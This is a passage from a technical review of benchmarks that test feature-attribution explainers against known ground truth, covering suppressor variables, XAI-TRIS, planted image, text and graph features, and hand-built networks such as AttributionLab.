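Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the worked example, the weights are (1, −1), the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The product Σₓw is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), and the output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which gives the suppressor x₂ a value of 0.

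*Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022), the group's first benchmark, used synthetic data with only linear dependencies. Most of the explainers tested, including LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish important features from suppressors. Methods based on activation patterns gave the best explanations. This was expected because an activation pattern measures a feature's covariance with the model's estimate of the target, which for an accurate linear model is nearly the same as the benchmark's ground truth. SHAPR, which did best on XAI-Bench, also shared that benchmark's definition of ground truth.

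In 2023 Wilming and co-authors used algebra instead of simulations to work out what various explainers return for small suppressor problems. They found that LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and Shapley values gave the suppressor non-zero scores. The Shapley result depends on the value function. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that one version gave the suppressor a score of zero, but only in that example and under a particular approximation.

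The same analysis applies to tests that remove a feature and measure how much the model's performance drops. In the worked example, replacing x₂ with its average makes the model return x₁ and raises its mean squared error from 0 to 1, the same error as always guessing 0. So an explainer that gives x₂ a high score will do well on a removal test and poorly on the association benchmark.

### How XAI-TRIS builds its images

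Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the idea to images and nonlinear tasks. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains one or both of two shapes from the game Tetris, a T and an L, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- Linear: a T near the top left means class 0, and an L near the bottom right means class 1.
- Multiplicative: the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background's pixel values instead of adding to them.
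- Moving: a single thinner T or L appears anywhere in the image, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The class is 0 if they match in this respect and 1 if they differ.

Each task comes with three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which every pixel has an independent random value. The second is the same kind of noise blurred with a filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. The third is a grayscale photograph from ImageNet. Each of the 12 resulting datasets has 40,000 images.

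Smoothing is what creates suppressors. A background pixel just outside the T carries no information about the class, but it does reveal roughly how bright the noise is inside the T, and a model can subtract it. For the additive tasks, the formula for an image is

$$x=\alpha\cdot\text{shape}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{background}$$

and Clark and colleagues chose α for each dataset so that models reached about 80% accuracy or more. Their choices suggest that the models did use the background:

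| Task and model | White noise: α, accuracy | Smoothed noise: α, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, logistic regression | 0.03, 89.7% | 0.02, 100.0% |
| Multiplicative, fully connected network | 0.64, 85.8% | 0.04, 89.2% |
| Moving, fully connected network | 0.575, 88.9% | 0.375, 99.5% |
| XOR, fully connected network | 0.1, 99.9% | 0.1, 100.0% |

On the first three tasks, the models did better with a weaker signal when the noise was smooth.

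The ground truth for an image is a mask, the set of pixels that belong to its shapes. Background pixels have a true importance of zero. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask includes the locations of both shapes, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. The two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are slightly blurred, so a random heat map would have about an eighth of its top pixels in the mask.

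One score, precision, is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. The other, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the heat map's importance would have to be moved to turn it into the mask. A model may need only some of the shape's pixels, and Clark and colleagues accept that an explanation showing only those would be equally correct. They designed both scores to penalize missing pixels less than false ones, but concede that missing pixels are still penalized somewhat.

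### What XAI-TRIS found

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on a logistic regression (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They also compared the explainers with two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself, none of which use the model.

In most cases, explanations scored worse with smoothed noise than with white noise, as the group had predicted. Models with similar accuracy also produced quite different heat maps, both inside the shapes and in the background. The Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours, beat nearly every explainer on the moving and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds.

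That result counts against using heat maps to find informative pixels, but it is weaker evidence that the explainers misreport the model. Against a smooth background, the shape has the only sharp edges in the image, so an edge detector is well suited to finding it. But the detector would return the same heat map for a model that ignored the shapes, so its high score can't mean that it explains the model. When an explainer highlights a background pixel, the benchmark can't show whether the explainer made a mistake or correctly found a pixel whose value the model subtracts.

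Two later papers try to raise the scores. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) used five transforms to remove correlations between pixels in smaller, 8 × 8 versions of the images, then trained new models on the transformed images. Three of the transforms brought average scores almost back to the white-noise level, though the improvement varied between explainers.

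It isn't clear that decorrelating the features removes suppressors. In the worked example, one of the three successful transforms replaces x₁ and x₂ with the uncorrelated features u₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/√5 and u₂ = (3x₂ − x₁)/√5, and the model becomes (2u₁ − u₂)/√5. u₂ still has half the weight of u₁. It now deserves some credit even when ground truth is defined by association with the label, because it contains part of x₁, but a reader who sees it highlighted might mistake it for x₂.

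*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts activation patterns to individual predictions. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear model, such as the one LIME fits, and computes how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training examples. PatternLocal did better than the other explainers tested on XAI-TRIS.

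They also give a small example with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the label is the sign of s₁s₂. Ordinary gradients give the suppressor x₃ a slope of s₁ − s₂, while PatternLocal gives it almost nothing in their simulation. However, their proof that PatternLocal gives it exactly zero uses the covariances of the full dataset, and giving nearby examples more weight changes those covariances. For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, with all variances equal to 1 and bell-shaped weights of width 1, the score of x₃ is 100% of x₁'s score with ordinary gradients and 29% with PatternLocal. With very narrow weights, the PatternLocal figure would stay close to 100%.

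### Features that are informative only together

In the XOR task, each pixel of the T is brighter in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Applied to one feature at a time, the association property would require a score of zero for every pixel in the mask. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting features that are associated with the label "by construction", so the experimenter's knowledge of the generator determines the mask.

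A smaller case shows why that knowledge is necessary. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, and y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Both features determine the label. Now suppose y and x₂ are the independent coin flips, and x₁ is a copy of y that is flipped whenever x₂ is 1. Here x₂ is noise that scrambles the copy, and a model needs it only to undo the scrambling, so it is a suppressor. Both processes produce exactly the same data distribution, so no statistic can reveal whether the true importance of x₂ is zero.

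Martin and Haufe accept this and bring in causal knowledge. (Their own example of features that matter only together multiplies two variables that are 0 or 1, where each feature is in fact informative alone. It works if the values are −1 and 1.) Their cc-Shapley values keep the Shapley formula but measure how much a feature changes the expected label when someone has set the other features by hand:

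$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

In the worked example, setting x₁ by hand cuts its link to both z and n, so knowing x₂ doesn't help predict z. The suppressor, x₂, therefore gets 0 in both orders. Setting x₂ by hand leaves x₁ informative about z, and x₁ gets ½(½ + 2) = 1.25. The scores no longer add up to the prediction of 2. The missing 0.75 is the score x₂ received under conditional removal.

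Martin and Haufe illustrate the benefit with a diabetes test that a patient takes after breakfast. Glucose rises by 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 if the patient has diabetes. Ordinary conditional Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective, because it could also explain a high reading. The cc-Shapley value of breakfast is zero. In a second simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values make it appear to lower the risk. The cc-Shapley values give the correct direction.

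The method needs the causal graph, which researchers rarely know for real data, and two fitted models for every subset of features. It also doesn't suit images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. More fundamentally, it explains the label without running the model being examined. Gjølbye and colleagues reject that approach for PatternLocal, saying that using the true label would explain the task rather than the model. Haufe is an author of both papers.

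### The case for reporting suppressors

In the breakfast example, a glucose reading of 130 means a 99% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate and well under 1% if they ate 100 grams. A patient who asks why the model predicted diabetes would reasonably expect the explanation to mention breakfast. Changing only the carbohydrate amount reverses the prediction, so an explanation of the model that assigns it zero importance omits something the model depends on.

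The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients formalizes this as a condition called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero score. In the worked example, the model outputs 2 for (1, −1) and 1 for (1, 0), so x₂ must have a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues regard such conditions as useful sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct.

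A suppressor also improves accuracy. With x₁ alone, the best prediction of z is x₁/2, which explains half of the target's variance. Adding x₂ explains the other half. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes that any importance measure should at least be linked to predictive power, and by that standard x₂ is clearly important. It also holds that the purpose of the measure determines whether a change in importance due to correlation is a distortion.

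Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific:

| Question about x₂ in the worked example | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone alters x₂ and leaves x₁ alone? | Yes |
| Would the best model be less accurate without x₂? | Yes |
| Does x₂ alone help to predict the target? | No |
| Would a change in the noise n change the target? | No |
| Would a change in the noise n change the model's output? | No, because x₁ would change by the same amount |

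Gjølbye and colleagues mention a model that detects epilepsy from one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A technician needs to know that the model will fail if the probe does. A surgeon who saw the unaffected region highlighted might think it was involved in the seizures. Haufe and colleagues likewise say that no single explanation can serve a regulator checking for discrimination, a physician worried about confounding and a developer who wants to delete unused inputs. Their benchmarks nevertheless compare every explainer with only the kind of ground truth the surgeon needs.

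### Whether a removal rule could satisfy both

The association property requires x₂ to score zero and sensitivity requires it to score non-zero, so no rule can satisfy both. Intervening on features in the real world, as *Causal Shapley Values* does, does not satisfy even the association property alone. It gives v({1}) = 1 and v({2}) = 0, so x₁ scores 1.5 and the suppressor x₂ scores 0.5, which is lower than under the other rules but not zero.

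A contrived rule can work for this model. It draws a missing x₂ from its usual distribution, but draws a missing x₁ so that it averages twice the value of x₂. Then v({1}) = 1 and v({2}) = −2 + 1 = −1, and the scores are 2 and 0. The score for x₂ is zero only because x₂ lowers v by 1 when it is added first and raises v by 1 when it is added second. The replacement values don't resemble the data, and a different model would need different ones.

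Changing the summary is more natural. Conditional removal gives (½, 0) here if each feature is scored by the effect of adding it to the empty set. For any model that predicts the expected label correctly, this method gives zero to every feature that is independent of the label. But it also gives zero to both features in the XOR task.

Even this depends on having a good model, because removal rules don't use the labels. Suppose the model x₁ − x₂ were badly trained and its target were really n. Then x₂ would predict the target perfectly, but every removal-based score would stay the same.

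## Planted features in images, text and graphs

Ground truth defined by association with the label doesn't depend on the model, so it can count a feature as important even when the model ignores it. Researchers can make this less likely by planting a feature that predicts the label and arranging the data so that no model can be accurate without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to photographs and text.

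Their motivating example is a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The centre stamps the time on its images, and its patients are much more likely to have cancer than the hospital's, so the network may learn to predict cancer from the stamp. Anyone who suspects this can compare predictions with and without the stamp. But people also use attributions to find artefacts that nobody suspected, and real data has no list of these to check the attributions against.

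### Making the planted feature necessary

Stamping every cancer image wouldn't prove that a network uses the stamp, because the network could still rely on the tumours. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and co-authors, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. A network trained on those images was also accurate when shown only the animals. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to BAM, a benchmark that pastes objects into scenes. If the scene alone predicts the label, a network can ignore the object, even when the object predicts the label too.

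Their own procedure therefore starts by weakening the link between the original features and the labels. It keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. If r is 0.8, a network that diagnoses every tumour correctly agrees with only 80% of the labels, and no other prediction from the original image can do better. With two classes, the highest possible accuracy from the original features is the larger of r and 1 − r, and at r = 0.5 the labels are random.

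The procedure then alters part of each image according to its new label, for example by stamping every image now labelled positive. A network can reach 100% accuracy by detecting the stamp. If it reaches 95%, at least 15 percentage points must come from the stamp when r is 0.8, and at least 45 when r is 0.5.

A network could beat the limit by luck on a small test set. With 200 test images and r = 0.9, a perfect diagnostician that ignored the stamp would have about a 0.8% chance of getting at least 190 right. With r = 0.5, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

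The absence of a stamp is also evidence, like the absence of a T in XAI-TRIS. Zhou and colleagues therefore give credit for the whole region R that any version of the manipulation could change, and they measure the share of attribution that falls inside it:

$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel i. At r = 0.5, they expect an accurate network's score to be close to 100%, whatever the region's size.

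### Watermarks on photographs of birds

For the image experiments, they collected photographs of bird species that networks easily confuse. They planted one of five artefacts: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested five methods on these networks: Gradient, LIME, a gradient-based version of SHAP, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which builds a heat map from a network's internal image filters).

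None of the five consistently scored near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heat map would score 40%. The explainers were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, so they could mislead someone asking why a prediction was negative. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in larger type, although users most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

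These scores are worrying for anyone who hopes to find unknown artefacts, but 69% may correctly describe the network. Suppose a network's score is 10w + s, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and s varies from −5 to 5 with the rest of the image. The sign of the score is always right, so accuracy is 100%. But for w = 1 and s = 5, the contributions from a baseline of zero are 10 and 5, so a perfect explainer would give the watermark only 67%. Training on random labels does little to preserve s, but a highly accurate network could still depend on it. Zhou and colleagues recognize that a prediction can depend on an uninformative feature, and say that methods concerned with performance shouldn't highlight one, but SHAP as they used it explains the prediction, not performance.

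The measure also penalizes faint noise. If a region covers 10% of the pixels and each has an attribution of 1, while every pixel outside has an attribution of 0.1, Attr% is only 53%, even though a reader would still find the artefact immediately in the heat map.

Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1. To work out how much credit the altered region deserved, they computed Shapley values with accuracy as the value function and only two players, the region and the rest of the image. For a network with accuracy p, the region's share is at least

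$$\frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}$$

For a perfect network this is 1.5 − r, which is 100% at r = 0.5, 70% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 1. SHAP's attributions to watermarks fell as r rose, as they should, but its attributions to the other artefacts did not show this trend.

The minimum of 50% at r = 1 is odd because the labels are then unchanged, so a network could identify every bird by its plumage without using the watermark. The watermark would still get half the credit because the method uses a form of conditional removal. It computes the accuracy with only the watermark present by averaging over images with the same watermark status. These images all have the same label, so accuracy stays at p whether or not the network uses the watermark. Zhou and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. It matters less near r = 0.5, where a network that did not use the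 watermark would lose its accuracy.

Even at r = 0.5, the ground truth is a location and a share of importance for a group of pixels, not a value for each pixel. The watermark consists of "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random within a rectangle. The benchmark treats the whole rectangle as one region, though the network might need only the letter "I".

### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

For the text experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it must have been using the articles.

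They examined the network's attention weights, which control how much each word counts when the network combines the words. People often read these weights as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of a review predicted the label, and those in the first half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention, slightly less than the random ones.

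This test can't fully establish that attention is a poor guide to which words matter. The network encodes each word in context before it computes the attention weights, so its representation of "beer" in "the beer" can include information about "the". Attention to "beer" could then reflect the network's use of "the".

Rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those words alone, did much better. When Zhou and colleagues set the selection rate between 7% and 15% of words, the models chose almost exactly the articles, with one exception that tended to choose the first few words of each review. When the articles in half of the review were random, one type of rationale model often selected them and missed informative articles.

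A single article is enough to reveal the label, so a model needs to select only one. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat one article as the minimum and full coverage as desirable. They recommend testing an explainer before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the explainer highlights that feature.

### A house planted in a graph

Benchmarks for graph neural networks usually plant a feature without reassigning any labels. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. The network repeatedly updates its description of each node using the descriptions of neighbouring nodes, then combines the descriptions into a prediction. In 2019, Ying and co-authors tested their method, GNNExplainer, by planting small shapes, called motifs, in random graphs and checking whether the explainer found them.

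In BA2-Motif, a widely used dataset, each graph is a random tree attached to either a "house" or a ring of five nodes. The house has a roof node A, upper corners B and C, and lower corners D and E, joined by the edges AB, AC, BC, BD, CE and DE. Without BC, it would be a five-node ring. *QGShap* (2025) tests whether an explainer can find BC, but many other studies count all five nodes as the ground truth. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways in which such a ground truth can fail, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarizes them. The house can illustrate all of these failures.

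A network may need only part of the motif to classify the graphs. The tree has no loops, so a network that detects the triangle ABC can classify every graph correctly. The correct explanation of this network highlights A, B and C, and gives D and E the same zero as the rest of the graph. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen motif node outranks a randomly chosen node outside the motif, with ties counting as half. The correct explanation scores 0.8 because D and E tie with the nodes outside the motif.

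Suppose the network outputs "house" if the graph contains either the triangle ABC or the square BCED. If removing a node also deletes its edges, the Shapley values are 0.38 each for B and C, 0.13 for A, and 0.05 each for D and E. The AUROC is 1, although the benchmark treats all five nodes as equally important and the largest Shapley value is almost eight times the smallest.

The network may also predict "ring" by default, unless it detects evidence of a house. If so, no part of the ring supports the prediction, and an explainer can't find the five nodes that the benchmark lists.

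A trivial explanation method can score well without running the network. In Ying's original datasets, the task is often to identify a node's role, such as "roof". Every node of the house is within two steps of A, so listing the nodes around A recovers most of the ground truth. Chaszczewicz cites a later comparison in which simple baselines, such as the web-ranking algorithm PageRank, almost always beat specialized explainers on these datasets.

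If the model is weak, a low score may again be the model's fault rather than the explainer's. For example, if the model relies on well-connected nodes in the tree, an explainer that correctly reports those nodes will score badly.

The architecture may also be unsuited to the planted rule. The network mixes each node's description with its neighbours', so the tree node attached to the house can affect the output and deserve some credit. A standard graph network also can't tell a six-node ring from two separate triangles if all nodes have the same features, because every node has two identical-looking neighbours. The network may therefore recognize the house by how many neighbours its nodes have, without detecting the triangle.

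### Two rules that both give perfect accuracy

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that good accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A BA2-Motif graph has 25 nodes, with 25 edges if it contains a ring and 26 if it contains a house. The average number of neighbours per node (the average degree) is therefore 2.00 or 2.08, and a network can classify every graph from that number alone. The same shortcut works for two of the three other datasets they examined.

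They trained three types of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and scored the explanations against two ground truths: the planted motif, and the set of nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average degree. The table gives the AUROC scores on BA2-Motif for Integrated Gradients and CAM, which divides a network's output into contributions from individual nodes.

| Network | Integrated Gradients: motif | Integrated Gradients: degree | CAM: motif | CAM: degree |
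|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

GESN, a network whose recurrent weights stay at their initial random values, seems to have learned the degree rule. A researcher who used the motif as ground truth would have blamed the explainers for GESN's lower scores. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GIN and GC learned the motif rule, which fits GIN's scores on this dataset. The evidence for GC is mixed, because both explainers matched the degree ground truth better than the motif on that network.

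Using explainers to discover which rule a network learned is also somewhat circular. On another dataset, Integrated Gradients matched the degree truth perfectly for both GIN and GC, while CAM scored only 0.847 for GIN and 0.900 for GC. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients favour well-connected nodes when the nodes have no meaningful features. Adding edges to the tree, so that a ring graph has as many edges as a house graph, would test the networks more directly.

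### Choosing better motifs

Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data with a known truth, because tests that delete parts of a real graph can miss a motif when another motif is enough for the same prediction. They built three benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls. According to Chaszczewicz, no explainer mastered all three, gradient methods had mixed results, and methods designed for graphs did poorly.

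The GraphXAI library followed their recommendations with a generator for synthetic graphs and modified real datasets so that each had a unique explanation. The ranking of explainers still depended on the data. SubgraphX, a method designed for graphs, did best on the synthetic data, and gradient methods did best on the three real datasets.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) compares the house with the triangle and square inside it using entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the label. It proposes searching for more informative motifs instead of assuming that the planted one is the ground truth. This can reveal that a smaller motif predicts the label as well as the house does. In BA2-Motif, however, the triangle, the square, the house and the edge count all leave no uncertainty, so entropy can't show which one a network uses.

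*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) addresses the architecture problem by using only patterns that standard graph networks can distinguish. Each node of a molecule starts with a colour for its chemical element. In every round it gets a new colour based on its neighbours' colours, so after three rounds its colour depends on the nodes within three steps. The method finds a colour that is much more common in one class, discards the molecules that break the rule "this colour means this class", and marks the surroundings of each node that has that colour as the ground truth.

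The resulting collection, OpenGraphXAI, contains 15 datasets of 901 to 5,872 molecules each. The patterns come from real molecules, although they don't necessarily correspond to meaningful chemical groups. The method guarantees that a suitable network can learn the rule, but a network might learn a different one, because discarding molecules that break one rule can leave others that also fit the remaining molecules perfectly, including rules based on only part of the marked pattern.

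*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) still uses the simpler ground truth, counting the five nodes of a planted motif as positive and every other node as negative.

### Masks that record only a location

Many image benchmarks also use a yes-or-no mask. In CLEVR-XAI, a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, and the mask marks the objects needed for each answer. The benchmark scores explanations by the share of attribution and the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask. SMERF, another benchmark of synthetic images, controls how complicated the network's rule is, and it revealed significant limitations in existing heat-map methods.

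When people draw the mask on a real image, the score may depend more on the network than on the explainer. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) took a network that detects lung conditions in X-rays and trained it further to move its Grad-CAM heat maps either into or out of the areas radiologists had marked. The table shows the hit rate, which is the share of images whose hottest point falls inside the marked area, and the AUC, which measures how well the network ranks patients with the condition above those without it.

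| Condition | Further training | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (wide central chest) | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM was the only explainer used, so a low hit rate alone can't show that Grad-CAM is bad. The experiment also doesn't show that the networks relied on different parts of the lungs. Baniecki and colleagues trained on the heat maps directly, which might have moved the maps without much changing what the networks relied on. They treat the score as a property of the network and explainer together, which is reasonable under either interpretation.

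Synthetic data remove some of this doubt. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes software that adds a short, class-specific pattern to a background signal and records its time window as the mask. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) treats scoring against such masks as a search problem, checking whether the highest attributions fall on the marked time points. A random explainer's expected score equals the share of points in the mask, about 0.1 if the pattern fills 10 of 100 points, so the study adjusts for the pattern's length. As in XAI-TRIS, a network may need only part of the marked window.

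*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* openly assumes that the network's decision regions match the shapes in its images. It considers this reasonable because the backgrounds don't predict which of the six shapes an image contains. A network that ignored the shapes could only guess, but one that uses them may not need the whole shape. The classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, and a network might identify a filled square from one corner and a little of the interior. The study also counts any attribution to the background as an error, although a network can use background pixels to cancel noise.

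Researchers can test part of the assumption by changing the planted feature after training. If they replace a circle with a square and the prediction changes to match, the network uses the shape. Replacing only a corner or the interior would show which parts of the shape it needs. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, which is another reason Lee and colleagues give for building their networks by hand.

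## Hand-built networks whose computation is known

A perfectly accurate network may still ignore some of the features planted in its training data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than chance when shown only the central ones. This shows that designing the data doesn't guarantee that a network will use the intended features. Two training images constrain a network very little, however, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

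Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand as well.

### A network that counts colours

The main network outputs the most common colour in an image, excluding the background. The background is dark grey, with RGB values of (20, 20, 20). Each image has four patches, each with its own colour, and every pixel in a patch is equally likely to be that colour or the background colour. The network has four modules.

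1. Number checks. These use ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1))$ returns 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such checks gives $I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x))$, which returns 1 only if x equals N.
2. Colour detectors. A detector for the colour (R, G, B) computes $\text{ReLU}(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2)$ at each pixel. For orange, (255, 127, 0), all three checks succeed and the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If any value is off by one, the result is 0.
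3. Counter. Convolutional layers add up each detector's outputs over the image. The individual weights can be uneven, as in a trained network, as long as every pixel ends up counting once.
4. Output. A few more layers pass the counts on unchanged, and a softmax converts them to probabilities: a colour with count $z_k$ gets $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

This design determines the ground-truth values. Pixels of the winning colour get +1 because they raise that colour's count. Pixels of the other colours get −1 because they raise a competitor's count, and background pixels get 0 because no detector responds to them.

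The signs are certain, but the sizes are a convention. Suppose an image has 12 red pixels, 10 blue and 5 green. Red's probability is 0.880, and turning one pixel into background has these effects:

| Pixel removed | Change in red's count | Change in red's probability | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1 | −0.150 | +1 |
| Blue | 0 | +0.072 | −1 |
| Green | 0 | +0.0004 | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues state that every coloured pixel affects the output equally. That is true for each colour's own count but not for the winning colour's probability, which a blue pixel affects about 160 times as much as a green one. If the output being explained is the red count, the blue and green pixels should have a ground-truth value of 0.

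### Which explainers found the coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues measured precision (the share of attribution that falls on the true pixels) and recall (how strongly an explainer marks the true pixels, after scaling its largest attribution to 1), and combined them into an F1 score. They scored positive and negative attributions separately, then both together using absolute values.

DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, located the coloured pixels well but often got the sign wrong, even for neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through the network, found many of the winning colour's pixels but none of the pixels that contribute negatively. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a design limit, since such methods usually start from the count before the softmax. But the other colours have no effect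 on that count, so these methods may be correctly explaining a different output.

LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution, so its scores depended on how the image was divided into segments. If a segment covers a whole patch, about half of its attribution falls on background pixels. Using Segment Anything, a newer segmentation tool, improved the results substantially.

### Black is not the background

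Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for any colour other than the four patch colours and the background, and connected them to the counter at random to imitate a trained network's unpredictable response to off-distribution inputs. Black (0, 0, 0), the usual replacement for a removed pixel, switches these channels on even though it looks almost the same as the background.

With black as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave random positive and negative attributions to the background, and occlusion tended to fail. With the true background colour as the baseline, both methods were much more precise. Occlusion was still imperfect, partly because it replaces a square of pixels at a time and can't separate the coloured pixels in the square from the rest.

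Part of the improvement for Integrated Gradients was guaranteed, because background pixels now equal the baseline. They get no credit whatever the network computes, so precision when signs are ignored must be perfect. The method still runs the network on unfamiliar colours, since the path from grey to orange passes through browns that no detector recognizes.

Another AttributionLab network, for which black is the true background, counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients had the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image in this test. However, Shapley values can still differ from the ground truth. An image with 90 white pixels has a remainder of 0, as does an all-black image, so the Shapley values must add up to 0. The white pixels are interchangeable, so each gets 0, although the ground truth gives each of them 1.

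Hao (2020) found in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* that a replacement value can have an unintended meaning in a hand-built network. The task was to detect certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" followed later by a "b". One of Hao's networks stores what it has read in a state, which an all-zero input resets. In "acb", the "c" is irrelevant, and deleting it leaves "ab", which still contains the pair. But occlusion replaces the "c" with zeros, which erases the network's record of the "a" and changes its answer, so occlusion gives the "c" credit.

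### Deletion tests against a known truth

Many studies without ground truth check an explainer by changing the pixels it ranks highest. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks how fast the predicted probability falls, while insertion adds them to a blank image. Sensitivity-N repeatedly removes N random pixels and correlates the changes in output with the sums of their attributions. Zhang and colleagues used black for missing pixels in all three tests and compared the resulting rankings of eight explainers with the ranking by F1 score.

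The table gives the rank correlations they report, along with values recalculated from the ranks they print, which don't match.

| Unfamiliar colours | Source of the correlation | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the count | Reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Disrupt the count | Recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Have no effect | Reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
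| Have no effect | Recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Either way, the tests agree better with the ground truth when black pixels don't disrupt the network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network's response to unfamiliar inputs. The insertion results fit this explanation: DeepSHAP ranked last of eight when black pixels disrupted the network and first when they didn't.

The deletion results don't.

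| Explainer | F1 rank, disrupted | Deletion rank, disrupted | F1 rank, undisrupted | Deletion rank, undisrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Extremal perturbation | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

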